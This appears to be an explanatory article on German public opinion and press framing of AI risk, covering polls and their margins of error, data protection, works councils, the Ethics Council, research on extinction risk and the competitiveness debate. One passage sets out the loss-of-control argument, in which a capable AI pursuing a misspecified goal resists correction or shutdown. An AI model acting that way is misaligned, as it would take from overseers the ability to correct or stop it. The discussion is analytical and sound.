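# German public opinion and media framing of AI risk

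## The warnings about AI, and how opinion and press coverage are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as answering questions, writing computer programs or completing multi-step work without help. It has spread quickly in Germany, where 58 percent of people aged 16 and over use it at work or in private, according to the digital industry association Bitkom (2026). Germans disagree about its main danger. Some think first of threats to privacy, working life and human dignity. Others fear that the country will miss out on the technology and grow poorer, and a third group believes that advanced AI could end humanity.

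In a Bitkom survey of 1,006 people, 49 percent feared that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Not-Aus-Schalter für alle KI-Systeme?* (2026). Observers often describe Germans as worried about data protection and not about extinction. Part of that picture appears in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* (Fersen, 2026), a commentary published in October, three weeks before the survey. Fersen writes that much of the German public regards talk of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, as sales material from Silicon Valley.

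Both accounts may be accurate, since Fersen describes an impression of public debate, while Bitkom surveyed individuals. Editors can ignore a fear that half their readers hold, and those readers may rarely think about it until an interviewer mentions it. How widespread the fear appears therefore depends largely on how pollsters and media researchers measure it.

### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

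An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or social collapse, whether or not humanity survives. Survey questions often don't distinguish between the two. The association Bitkom asked about AI wiping out humanity, which is an existential risk. It also asked whether AI in the wrong hands endangers humanity, and a respondent could say yes to that while thinking of a cyberattack on hospitals.

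The first of the well-known warnings was the pause letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its single sentence, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The press release lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

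On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went beyond a pause and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reproduces the statement.

The warnings of autumn 2026 came from inside AI companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI follow human intentions, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. By 14 September, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development across the industry. *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig et al.,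 2026) contains statements prompted by that call. The Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with expert comment, published it the same day. *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (Deutschlandfunk, 2026) brought the question of extinction to a national public radio audience and included experts who thought the warnings exaggerated.

### How a survey measures opinion

A representative survey depends on selecting people at random from the whole population, for instance by dialling random landline and mobile numbers. The polling institute then weights the answers. If too few young men took part, for example, each young man's answer counts for a little more. One of Bitkom's 2026 surveys covered 1,003 people aged 16 and over, interviewed by telephone.

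Because another random thousand people would give slightly different answers, every result has a margin of error, which Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, describe as the pollster's "wiggle room". For a simple random sample the usual formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of people asked. With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50 percent it comes to 3.1 percentage points. Forum Research's *Margin Of Error* puts the meaning in everyday terms: the true share lies within that distance of the result 19 times out of 20.

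With a margin of error of about 3 points, Bitkom's 49 percent could be anywhere from about 46 to 52 percent. The survey therefore cannot show whether a narrow majority or a large minority fears extinction, but it does show that the fear is not limited to a small fringe. Comparisons between two surveys are less certain because both have a margin of error. If each survey has 1,000 respondents and the shares are near 50 percent, a change of less than about 4.4 points may be due to chance.

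Results for age groups or party supporters need more caution. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, gives a margin of error of 7.1 points for the 299 women aged 18 to 29 in one of its surveys, while the simple formula would give 5.7. Much of such a gap usually comes from weighting, which counts some answers more than others and so makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Langer Research calls the correction for this the design effect. A German survey of 1,000 people may contain only 150 or 200 respondents under 30, so a difference of a few points between them and their parents' generation means little.

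These calculations don't account for how a question is worded. In October 2020 Bitkom (2020) asked 1,004 people about the future of AI, and 20 percent believed that machines would at some point take over the world. The 49 percent from 2026 does not show that fear more than doubled, because the first question was about what people believed *would* happen and the second was about what they feared *could* happen. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely can answer no to the first and yes to the second without having changed their mind. Opinion may well have changed in those six years, but these two figures cannot show by how much.

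Pollsters can also attach a reason to a proposal. In another Bitkom survey, 56 percent wanted looser AI rules so that Germany would become more competitive. A respondent who cares about competitiveness and has never thought about AI rules will tend to agree. The share might have been quite different if interviewers had given no reason and asked whether the rules should be looser, be stricter or stay as they are.

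The choice of what to put on a list matters as much for the puzzle about data protection. In acatech's *What Germans think about technology* (2026), respondents rated the importance of several tasks for Germany's future on a scale from 0 to 10. The list included data protection on the internet and digital sovereignty, the aim of relying less on foreign technology, but not the prevention of an AI catastrophe. The ratings can show how much data protection matters compared with jobs or domestic security, but they can't show indifference to extinction because respondents weren't asked to rate it. Bitkom's question shows that many people share a fear, but not whether they would put it ahead of anything else.

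### Who pays for the surveys

Most German figures on AI come from organisations with a stake in the subject. The most frequent source is Bitkom, an association whose members make, sell and use digital technology, and its subsidiary Bitkom Research conducts the interviews. Bitkom wants companies and households to adopt AI and has argued for lighter regulation, so its questions about competitiveness warrant scrutiny. It has still published results that are uncomfortable for the industry. *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* ("Germans want more AI safety", 2026), its release on the November survey, is one example. According to IT Finanzmagazin, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, blamed the loss of trust on "theoretical alarmism" as well as actual security incidents, and said that safety must now receive attention alongside performance. The industry also has commercial reasons to worry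 about public fear of AI, because it needs customers.

The TÜV association represents Germany's technical inspection companies, which test cars, lifts and industrial plants and would like to test AI systems too. When it asks people whether independent bodies should check AI before it reaches the market, a yes supports the business its members hope to build. Respondents may still be sincere, since Germans are familiar with TÜV inspections and can easily understand the idea of a test badge for software.

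acatech, the national academy of science and engineering, advises governments on technology. It describes its annual survey, the TechnikRadar, as a basis for discussion and an early-warning system for controversies over technology. Its sympathies lie with engineering, but it has less to gain from any one answer than a trade association has, and it has repeated many of its questions since 2017, which makes its trends easier to trust. The polling institute Forsa interviewed 2,009 German speakers online for the 2026 edition. For comparison, bidt (2025), a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, surveyed 9,031 people aged 14 and over, partly by telephone and partly online. A random sample of that size has a margin of only about one point, though a badly worded question would be just as misleading with nine thousand respondents as with one thousand.

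Broadcasters commission surveys because they need news, which favours topical questions with striking answers that suit a headline. For example, RTL and ntv commissioned a Forsa survey in which a large majority saw the misuse of AI as a danger to democracy, according to *Umfrage* (2026), a report on the website FinanzNachrichten.

Campaign groups use surveys to show that the public is on their side, and an American case shows how they can overstate the results. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its superintelligence statement. Only 5 percent of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, and 64 percent opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent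 of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The 64 percent figure supports his case better, because he appears to have reached 95 percent by subtracting 5 from 100, which counts people with no opinion and people who merely want some regulation as opponents of a race.

### How researchers measure press coverage

Researchers use surveys to record people's answers and content analysis to study what people read. In content analysis, they code many articles by fixed rules, by hand or by computer, and count what the articles contain, often frames. A frame is the storyline a writer uses to present what a problem is, who is responsible for it and what should be done. For example, one newspaper can present a new chatbot as a breach of privacy that regulators should stop, while another presents it as an American product that German companies failed to build.

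Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, worked with six frames, which they applied to Swiss, German, British and American newspapers:

- "boon and bane", in which AI brings either a golden age or the downfall of humanity
- progress, which covers practical benefits and also concrete harms such as misuse and loss of privacy
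- economic consequences
- scientific and technical uncertainty
- ethics and morality
- public accountability, the call for rules and oversight

Articles that take opposing positions can use the same frame. An article about lost jobs and one about higher productivity both use the economic frame, so counting frames alone does not distinguish them. Zai and colleagues therefore recorded positions as well. In their scheme, a warning about extinction falls under "boon and bane", as do the most euphoric predictions.

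They also measured standing, which a person or group has when the media quote them as a speaker with a view of their own rather than only writing about them. The professors whose comments the Science Media Center circulated in September 2026 gained standing wherever a newspaper quoted them. Powerful and well-resourced speakers gain standing more easily, and who has standing affects which frames reach readers.

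Human coders can recognise irony, or a journalist who reports a claim in order to reject it, but they are slow. Computers can process thousands of articles but miss much of this. When Zai and colleagues compared the methods, the automated one identified topics fairly reliably but did worse on frames, largely because it could not identify individual positions. It also overestimated the role of politicians, who are often named in articles without saying anything in them, and underestimated that of journalists, who frame a story without naming themselves.

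*Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) uses an automated count to measure German press coverage of AI. It was part of MeMo:KI, the "Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence", a project at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies that tracked opinion and press coverage. The researchers collected 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 from widely read national, regional and specialist media. They kept only articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening paragraph. An algorithm then searched for groups of words that tend to occur together. The researchers read the typical words and sample articles for each group, two coders named the groups independently, and the team settled on 25 topics.

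Each of these steps shapes the result. A report on police surveillance that mentions AI only in its sixth paragraph is left out of the sample. One of the topics, "Future AI", combines dystopias with utopias, so its size doesn't measure how many writers took extinction seriously. Kieslich and colleagues' sample also ends before the pause letter, as does Zai and colleagues' sample, which stops in November 2022. Neither study can therefore show how German newspapers treated the warnings.

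### Older disputes and the law

Germans had argued about computers, dangerous technology and power in the workplace long before chatbots, and they still draw on the language of those disputes. In 1983 citizens' groups called for a boycott of the federal government's planned national census, and on 15 December the Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of the census law. The court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and personal freedom. Under this right, people decide in principle who may collect and use data about them, and the state needs a clear law and an overriding public interest to limit the right. The judges reasoned that citizens who cannot tell what others know about them may stop exercising other freedoms, such as attending a demonstration. Data protection has had constitutional status in Germany ever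 since, which helps explain why Germans discuss it as a matter of dignity and democracy as well as consumer choice.

The nuclear dispute concerned physical catastrophe. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and their movement helped create the Green party. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 brought radioactive rain to southern Germany. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, parliament voted to close all reactors, and the last three shut down in April 2023, weeks after the pause letter. Opponents of nuclear power thought this showed that a democracy can give up a technology because of a small chance of disaster. Critics of the exit thought an industrial country was damaging itself out of fear. Media research also uses some vocabulary from the nuclear debate. The "runaway train", one of the images that Zai and colleagues place under "boon and bane", comes partly from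 a 1989 study of how Americans debated nuclear power.

German employees have a legal say over new technology at work through co-determination, their right to share in company decisions. Staff in a workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act of 1972, an employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, before introducing technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Many AI tools fall under this rule, so unions and works councils often first encounter AI in negotiations.

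The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI by level of risk, applies in Germany. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places strict requirements on high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, which include problems of human control, according to the law's preamble.

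## The view that privacy, work and human dignity come first

People who put privacy, work and human dignity first usually start with decisions that someone has already handed to a machine. For example, a job centre might use software to rank the unemployed, a police force might search merged databases for suspects, or a call centre might measure how quickly its staff answer. Each case has an affected person, an authority or company that chose the system, and often a law under which that person can complain. They want politicians to deal with such cases before turning to machines that don't exist yet. Most of them think AI can do harm, but they see the danger in the people and companies that control it.

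### Data protection

On 31 March 2023, nine days after the pause letter, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, said that a similar block was possible in Germany but that the decision lay with the federal states, whose authorities supervise private companies. The states did not block the chatbot, but in April several of their authorities sent OpenAI questions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and gave it until June to answer. Marit Hansen, the commissioner for Schleswig-Holstein, said the authorities wanted to know whether the company had assessed the risks to personal data and had them under control.

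The problem was that OpenAI had trained its chatbot on huge amounts of text from the internet, including text about real people who had never agreed to this. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for such use, and people have the right to see what it holds about them and have it corrected or deleted. A clerk can find and change an entry in a customer database, but a language model stores information from its training across billions of numbers, with no single number holding a person's date of birth. If a chatbot wrongly describes someone as a convicted criminal, its maker can filter the answer but can't easily correct the underlying model. In May 2024, a joint task force of the European authorities said that companies cannot excuse a breach by claiming that compliance is technically impossible.

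By then the German authorities had lost much of their influence over the case, because an Irish subsidiary of OpenAI had become responsible for European users in February 2024, which made the Irish regulator the lead authority. Even so, the episode shows a practical advantage of the data protection approach, which is that an authority can demand answers by a fixed date and impose fines, whereas the signatories of the pause letter could only ask laboratories to stop.

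Civil rights lawyers have also used data protection against the state. The Society for Civil Rights, a Berlin organisation that brings test cases, challenged police laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed software to combine and analyse data from separate police files. Hesse used software from the American company Palantir. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held that both laws violated informational self-determination, a right it derived in its 1983 census ruling, because they let the police use a powerful tool without requiring a sufficiently concrete danger. Such searches can draw in witnesses, victims and people who reported a crime.

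The Humanistische Union, another civil rights organisation, has published an essay that presents AI, once a specialist technical subject, as a matter for society, politics and business. According to an editorial in its journal, vorgänge, the opening article by Stefan Hügel begins with scientists who fear that self-improving AI could displace humans in the long run, and with their calls for a moratorium. Hügel then turns to surveillance, political manipulation through false information and deepfakes, targeted messages and opaque systems. He treats the long-term warning as part of the subject, which is some evidence against the idea that Germans who care about data protection have no interest in human extinction.

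### Work and co-determination

Works councils usually encounter AI when an employer wants to buy it. Suppose a company plans to introduce an assistant that drafts emails. The assistant records who typed what and when, and because managers could use those records to judge performance, the employer needs the council's agreement. Few councils want to refuse outright, but they can ask for something in return, such as a ban on looking at individual records, training during working hours, or a promise not to dismiss anyone for several years. The two sides write the terms into a works agreement, which binds the employer and gives employees rights they can enforce in court.

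Parliament strengthened the position of works councils in 2021. Employers must now inform them in good time of plans to use AI, and a council that has to assess an AI system may call in an expert without first proving that it needs one. The councils' say over guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals also applies when employers use AI to help draw them up.

The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) has called for a separate law on employee data, and published its own draft in 2022. It also wants works councils to have a stronger say over training and staffing, since their existing right to block a system applies when the system can monitor employees, not when it threatens jobs. The Hamburg labour court applied this test in January 2024, when a works council tried to stop a manufacturer from letting staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through their own private accounts. The court rejected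 the council's request because the employer could not see what employees typed and therefore could not monitor them.

In Germany, unions can strike over job losses if they are seeking a collective agreement. In 2025 TikTok planned to close a Berlin department where about 150 people checked videos for prohibited content, and to give the work to AI and outside contractors. The service union ver.di called strikes that July and demanded severance pay of three years' salary. It was negotiating over whether the workers or TikTok, which could afford to pay, would bear the cost of automation.

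Worry about jobs extends well beyond the unions. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on the labour market, limited knowledge of the subject and considerable demand for government action. They also observe that AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies. Co-determination might help explain this in Germany, where employers and works councils settle many disputes within individual workplaces, but not in the United States, where few employees have comparable rights.

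Negotiation has limits even in Germany, where fewer than half of private-sector employees have a works council and no council can bargain over how a laboratory in California trains its models. A works council representative who never mentions human extinction may simply be keeping to matters on which the council has a legal say.

### The Ethics Council's test

The German Ethics Council is an independent body of experts that advises the federal government and parliament. On 20 March 2023, two days before the pause letter, it published *Mensch und Maschine*, a 287-page opinion that the president of parliament had requested in October 2020. The opinion's central question, as worded in the English summary, *Humans and Machines* (2023), is "Will the use of AI increase or diminish human authorship and options for action?"

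The Council uses "authorship" to mean people's experience of themselves as the source of their actions, which it regards as the basis of autonomy and responsibility. To apply the test, an assessor first establishes which task is moving to a machine and how much of it people will still do. The assessor then considers each affected group separately, because the same system can give a manager more options and a claimant fewer. The assessor also considers long-term effects, such as the loss of a skill that people no longer practise. The Council rules out complete replacement where a task depends on people meeting each other.

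Software that helps a doctor detect a tumour earlier gives patient and doctor more options. The Council wants all relevant patients to have access to such a tool if careful studies prove it superior. But doctors who rely on it may lose their own ability to read images. Therapy apps can reach people who would otherwise get help too late or never, but users may become emotionally attached to them, and some critics expect the number of human therapists to shrink.

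Public administration is the clearest case of diminished agency. The Council discusses AMAS, an Austrian system that predicts a person's chances of finding work, which critics say puts savings ahead of individual need. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's result more readily than a human's. An official with the final say may come to approve every recommendation, so that the software in effect decides. As one remedy, the Council wants an examination of whether to reverse the duty to give reasons, so that officials would have to justify following a recommendation. They now tend to have to explain only why they depart from one.

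This concern has deep roots in German law. The constitution begins with human dignity, and the Constitutional Court has long held that the state violates it by treating a person as a mere object. The German Ethics Council uses similar language in describing people who become the objects of a system's "decisions" about social services. When the Council presented its opinion on humans and machines, the speakers emphasized the people about whom others decide (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, 2023).

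The Council's argument also covers privacy. People who think someone is watching may change their behaviour, which the Council calls a chilling effect, and this leaves them with fewer options even if nobody misuses their data. But the Council also warns that interpreting data protection law too strictly can obstruct patient care and research. It wants new ways to use data for the common good, which differs from the stereotype that Germans put data protection above everything else.

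The test has no common scale for weighing one group's gain against another's loss, so two careful assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system. The Council's main safeguard is that widening some people's options must not come at the expense of others, especially disadvantaged people. The test could also cover extinction or a loss of control, which would narrow human agency more than anything else. However, the Council applied it to medicine, schools, public communication and administration, where AI was already changing people's lives or might soon do so. The Council's view of machines also leaves little room for a system that pursues its own aims.

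### Whether machines can have intentions

The German Ethics Council prefers a strict definition of action as purposive, intentional and controlled. It argues that software has no intentions of its own and therefore doesn't act, however much it changes the world. In the Council's view, only someone who can act can be responsible, so responsibility stays with the people who build, buy and use the system. The Council considers it inappropriate to treat machines as persons, now or in the foreseeable future. Armin Grunwald, a technology researcher and Council member, gave the practical conclusion in the title of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *We insist that people continue to have the last word* (2023).

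The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, a former federal minister of state for culture, belonged to the Council's working group. He and the writer Nathalie Weidenfeld had set out similar ideas in *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018). Digital humanism, in their sense, is the view that digital technology should extend human authorship and that people should not think of machines as persons or of persons as machines. People weigh reasons when they decide something and can accept or reject them, whereas a computer moves from one state to the next according to its program and inputs. When it produces a sentence about regret, it simulates the feeling without having it.

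Nida-Rümelin also appeals to mathematical logic. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is provable. Nida-Rümelin takes such results as evidence that human reasoning is more than executing an algorithm. The inference is weak because nobody has shown that humans can do this for every statement either. If they can't, the theorem doesn't distinguish them from machines.

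Markus Gabriel, a philosopher in Bonn, reaches a similar conclusion from biology. In *Der Sinn des Denkens* (2018) he treats thinking as a sense that living creatures have, like sight or hearing. He considers an AI system a model of thinking, which need not share the properties of what it represents, just as a map of a mountain has no altitude. Richard David Precht, a bestselling German philosopher, argues in *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* (2020) that human intelligence serves feelings and needs that machines lack. Without these, a machine has no desire for power, so he thinks people who imagine a domineering superintelligence are projecting human ambition onto it. He worries more about the companies and states that use AI for profit and control, and he opposes programming machines to make moral decisions about people.

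An old dispute about the mind underlies this view. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, so a computer could in principle have one. The Ethics Council objects by citing the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese gives competent-looking answers to Chinese questions by following written instructions, without understanding the questions or the answers. The Council adds that human reason depends on having a body and a life among other people.

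An AI system can be dangerous without having intentions, whether or not it understands anything. A chess program has no desire to win, but it still beats its opponent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) presents the usual argument about loss of control, which begins with the difficulty of specifying what people want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. A capable system that pursues a badly specified goal could resist correction because being switched off would prevent it from reaching the goal. The argument does not require the system to have feelings or consciousness. The German Ethics Council grants that machines strongly influence what people can do "even if they are not acting themselves".

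Denying that AI has intentions therefore answers the question of who is to blame. It would bear on safety only if a system without a body or an understanding of meaning could never become capable enough to be dangerous. The Council suggests that lacking a body limits how far AI can develop. But models without bodies now complete multi-step work that once seemed to require human judgement, so any such limit is higher than many people assumed in 2018.

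In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a catastrophe caused by a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from one caused by smaller harms that accumulate and weaken societies until they can no longer absorb a shock. On the second account, the manipulation, surveillance and dependence that concern German critics are possible steps towards catastrophe. This account does not depend on one powerful machine, so someone could accept everything Gabriel says about thinking and still find it plausible.

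### A review of the research on extinction

The most systematic criticism of extinction research from Germany comes from researchers in technology assessment, who study the social consequences of technology and advise politicians. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. All three are affiliated with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where Grunwald also works. Bareis is also at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. The German research ministry funded the work.

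The three researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic literature, on 27 September 2024. The search combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", and also covered "rogue AI". It produced 233 entries, of which 45 were duplicates. The researchers kept 110 of the remaining 188 after reading the abstracts, then dropped 29 of those on closer reading for not meeting the criteria, which included a main focus on existential risk. At least two of the researchers read each paper in the final sample. They recorded how it defined AI and risk, how it dealt with time and probability, and which economic, material and social conditions it considered.

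Many of the papers describe AI in human terms. Some measure its progress by contests against people, from chess to examinations, and infer general ability from success in a narrow test. Others define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or awareness of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues complain that such authors tend to assume, without explaining how, that better algorithms will produce these states. The papers also move quickly from today's AI to artificial general intelligence, a term they often leave vague but which usually means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks.

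The criticism of growth models concerns the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and so advances ever faster. A simple way to write the idea is

rate of improvement = k × Iᵃ

where I is the system's ability, k is a positive constant and the exponent a describes how far greater ability speeds up further progress. If a equals 1, growth is exponential. If a is greater than 1, it is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity within a finite time. If a is less than 1, ability still grows, but by a shrinking percentage each year.

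Bareis and colleagues rely on the philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper is one of the 81. Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified their growth assumptions. Good ideas become harder to find, chips become harder to shrink, and any route to better AI eventually meets physical limits. These are reasons to expect a lower value of a, or an end to rapid growth at some point, but they don't establish that rapid growth will end before AI becomes dangerous. Measurements of AI progress could help settle the matter, but a literature review can only show how well other people have argued.

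Bareis and colleagues also distrust numerical forecasts. One author in the sample puts the chance of general AI arriving within a few years at 5 percent, and several cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061. The team thinks such figures make speculation look like measurement and pressure politicians to act. But calling a scenario implausible is also a judgement about probability, and a number at least shows how strong that judgement is.

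Bareis and colleagues point out that almost none of the papers discusses the chips, server farms, investment and political conditions on which AI depends. One exception compares runaway AI to a corporate economy that already pursues a single goal, the return on capital. Bareis and colleagues offer policymakers a checklist of questions, such as who owns the infrastructure, whether an argument accounts for economic and material constraints, and whether the people making it gain from the attention. They advise moving the debate from the worst conceivable outcome to the conditions under which companies build and deploy AI.

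This advice is useful even to someone who fears extinction, because governments could slow development by acting on the same few companies and narrow supply of advanced chips. The team's conclusion that extinction scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures is harder to accept, because a claim can be true even if the arguments for it are poor. The sample itself includes a paper that defines dangerous AI by abilities such as planning, persuasion and hacking, rather than states of mind. The researchers acknowledge that their databases miss some views in the field, including many critical ones. The search also leaves out preprints and company reports, where much technical safety research appears, and everything published after September 2024.

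Their account of American politics is even weaker. They say the ties of people such as the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring the extinction agenda into US policymaking. But Andreessen has ridiculed that agenda in print, and Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

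Bareis and colleagues argue that attention is limited, so attention given to one possible future is taken from another or from a present problem. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which is not a German text, argues more sharply that the extinction thesis serves mainly as an ideological distraction from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. The paper also describes current models as narrow, a word that already fit poorly in 2025, when a chatbot could write programs, translate contracts and explain a medical diagnosis.

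Swoboda and colleagues break down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Critics say such talk has four distracting effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not yet exist. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

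The philosophers find little support for this claim. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023 as alarm about it grew, but the success of ChatGPT explains both. Executives influence policy in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. The philosophers accept some trade-offs, since cleaning biased training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of their American examples, President Biden's order on AI, is out of date because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has an interest in the answer.

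In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in the European Parliament. That December, negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act, whose rules cover hiring software as well as large-scale risks. Talk of extinction at the highest level did not keep present harms out of the law, but it is much harder to tell whether it affected how many officials work on each problem.

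In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect individuals, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, while a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely and how serious the outcomes would be, and in the third they gave all three ratings.

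Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. Across all groups in the third and largest experiment, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

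One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance. After correction for this, the probability of seeing such a difference by chance was 5.1 percent, just above the usual threshold of 5 percent. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction. A large distraction effect in individual readers is therefore unlikely, at least shortly after they read a few headlines.

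Most German critics suspect that years of talk about extinction influence what ministries fund, whom parliaments invite and which problems regulators take up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, treats Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as evidence that such talk doesn't distract individuals, but leaves open whether it affects institutions. The participants in those experiments were also not German. Experiments with readers can't measure institutional effects, but researchers could study them by comparing budgets, hearings and enforcement cases before and after the warnings of 2023.

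*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that campaigners gain more support by talking about jobs, relationships and mental health than about extinction. It suggests that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate accelerating change and see no role for themselves in a story in which everyone dies. Social Change Lab found a similar pattern in a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults, according to the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. If Germans respond similarly, unions and data protection groups have little reason to fear losing supporters to extinction campaigners. The campaigners have more reason to seek their help, since the same independent inspection of AI systems could check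 for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

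## The view that Germany's main risk is falling behind

Industry associations, much of the business press and recent federal governments fear that Germany will adopt AI too slowly and produce too little of it. In their view, AI will decide which countries stay prosperous, Germany already relies on American and Chinese suppliers, and heavy rules or public alarm will make its position worse. Few of them deny that AI is risky, but they think a poorer and more dependent country would have less power to address the risks.

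By September 2026, 57 percent of companies used AI, almost three times as many as two years earlier, according to Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). Most of those using it became more competitive, but one company in three saw AI as a threat to its existence.

### From general AI to national power

Bitkom set out the argument most fully in *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen*, a July 2026 position paper that asks the government to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper treats the arrival of AGI between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, as likely enough to plan for. It cites a survey of several thousand AI researchers, published in 2024, who on average put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by the early 2030s and 50 percent by the 2040s. It acknowledges that the pace of progress has repeatedly surprised these researchers and that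 some of their answers contradicted each other.

Bitkom also relies on measurements by METR, an American research organisation that tests how long a programming task AI models can complete on their own, measured by the time a professional would need. The longest task they could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The faster pace amounts to sixteenfold growth in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the slower pace.

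Bitkom uses much the same forecasts as people who want to slow AI down, but it draws a different conclusion because it expects the states that control such systems to gain lasting economic and military dominance. Its best example is from June 2026, when the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading models. Anthropic responded by switching both off completely at short notice. It has since released a newer Fable for general use, but a German company that had built a product on the old one would have had no say in either decision.

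The argument is also about money. According to Bitkom, German AI start-ups attracted 13.2 billion euros of investment from 2013 to 2024, compared with 470 billion in the United States. The American figure is almost nine times as high per person. Bitkom calculates that the federal government plans to spend just over one billion euros on non-military AI in 2027, about 0.2 percent of its budget. Bitkom wants faster permits for data centres, more venture capital, easier access to data and a state that buys far more AI. It argues that these measures would help with weak growth even if AI progress suddenly slowed.

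Other advocates of a stronger German industry are more cautious about how much to build. The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, a commission on competition and AI, also recommends that the government build up independent data centres and cloud services, but in steps that follow actual demand. This would reduce the risk of expensive data centres going unused.

### What Germans told Bitkom about dependence

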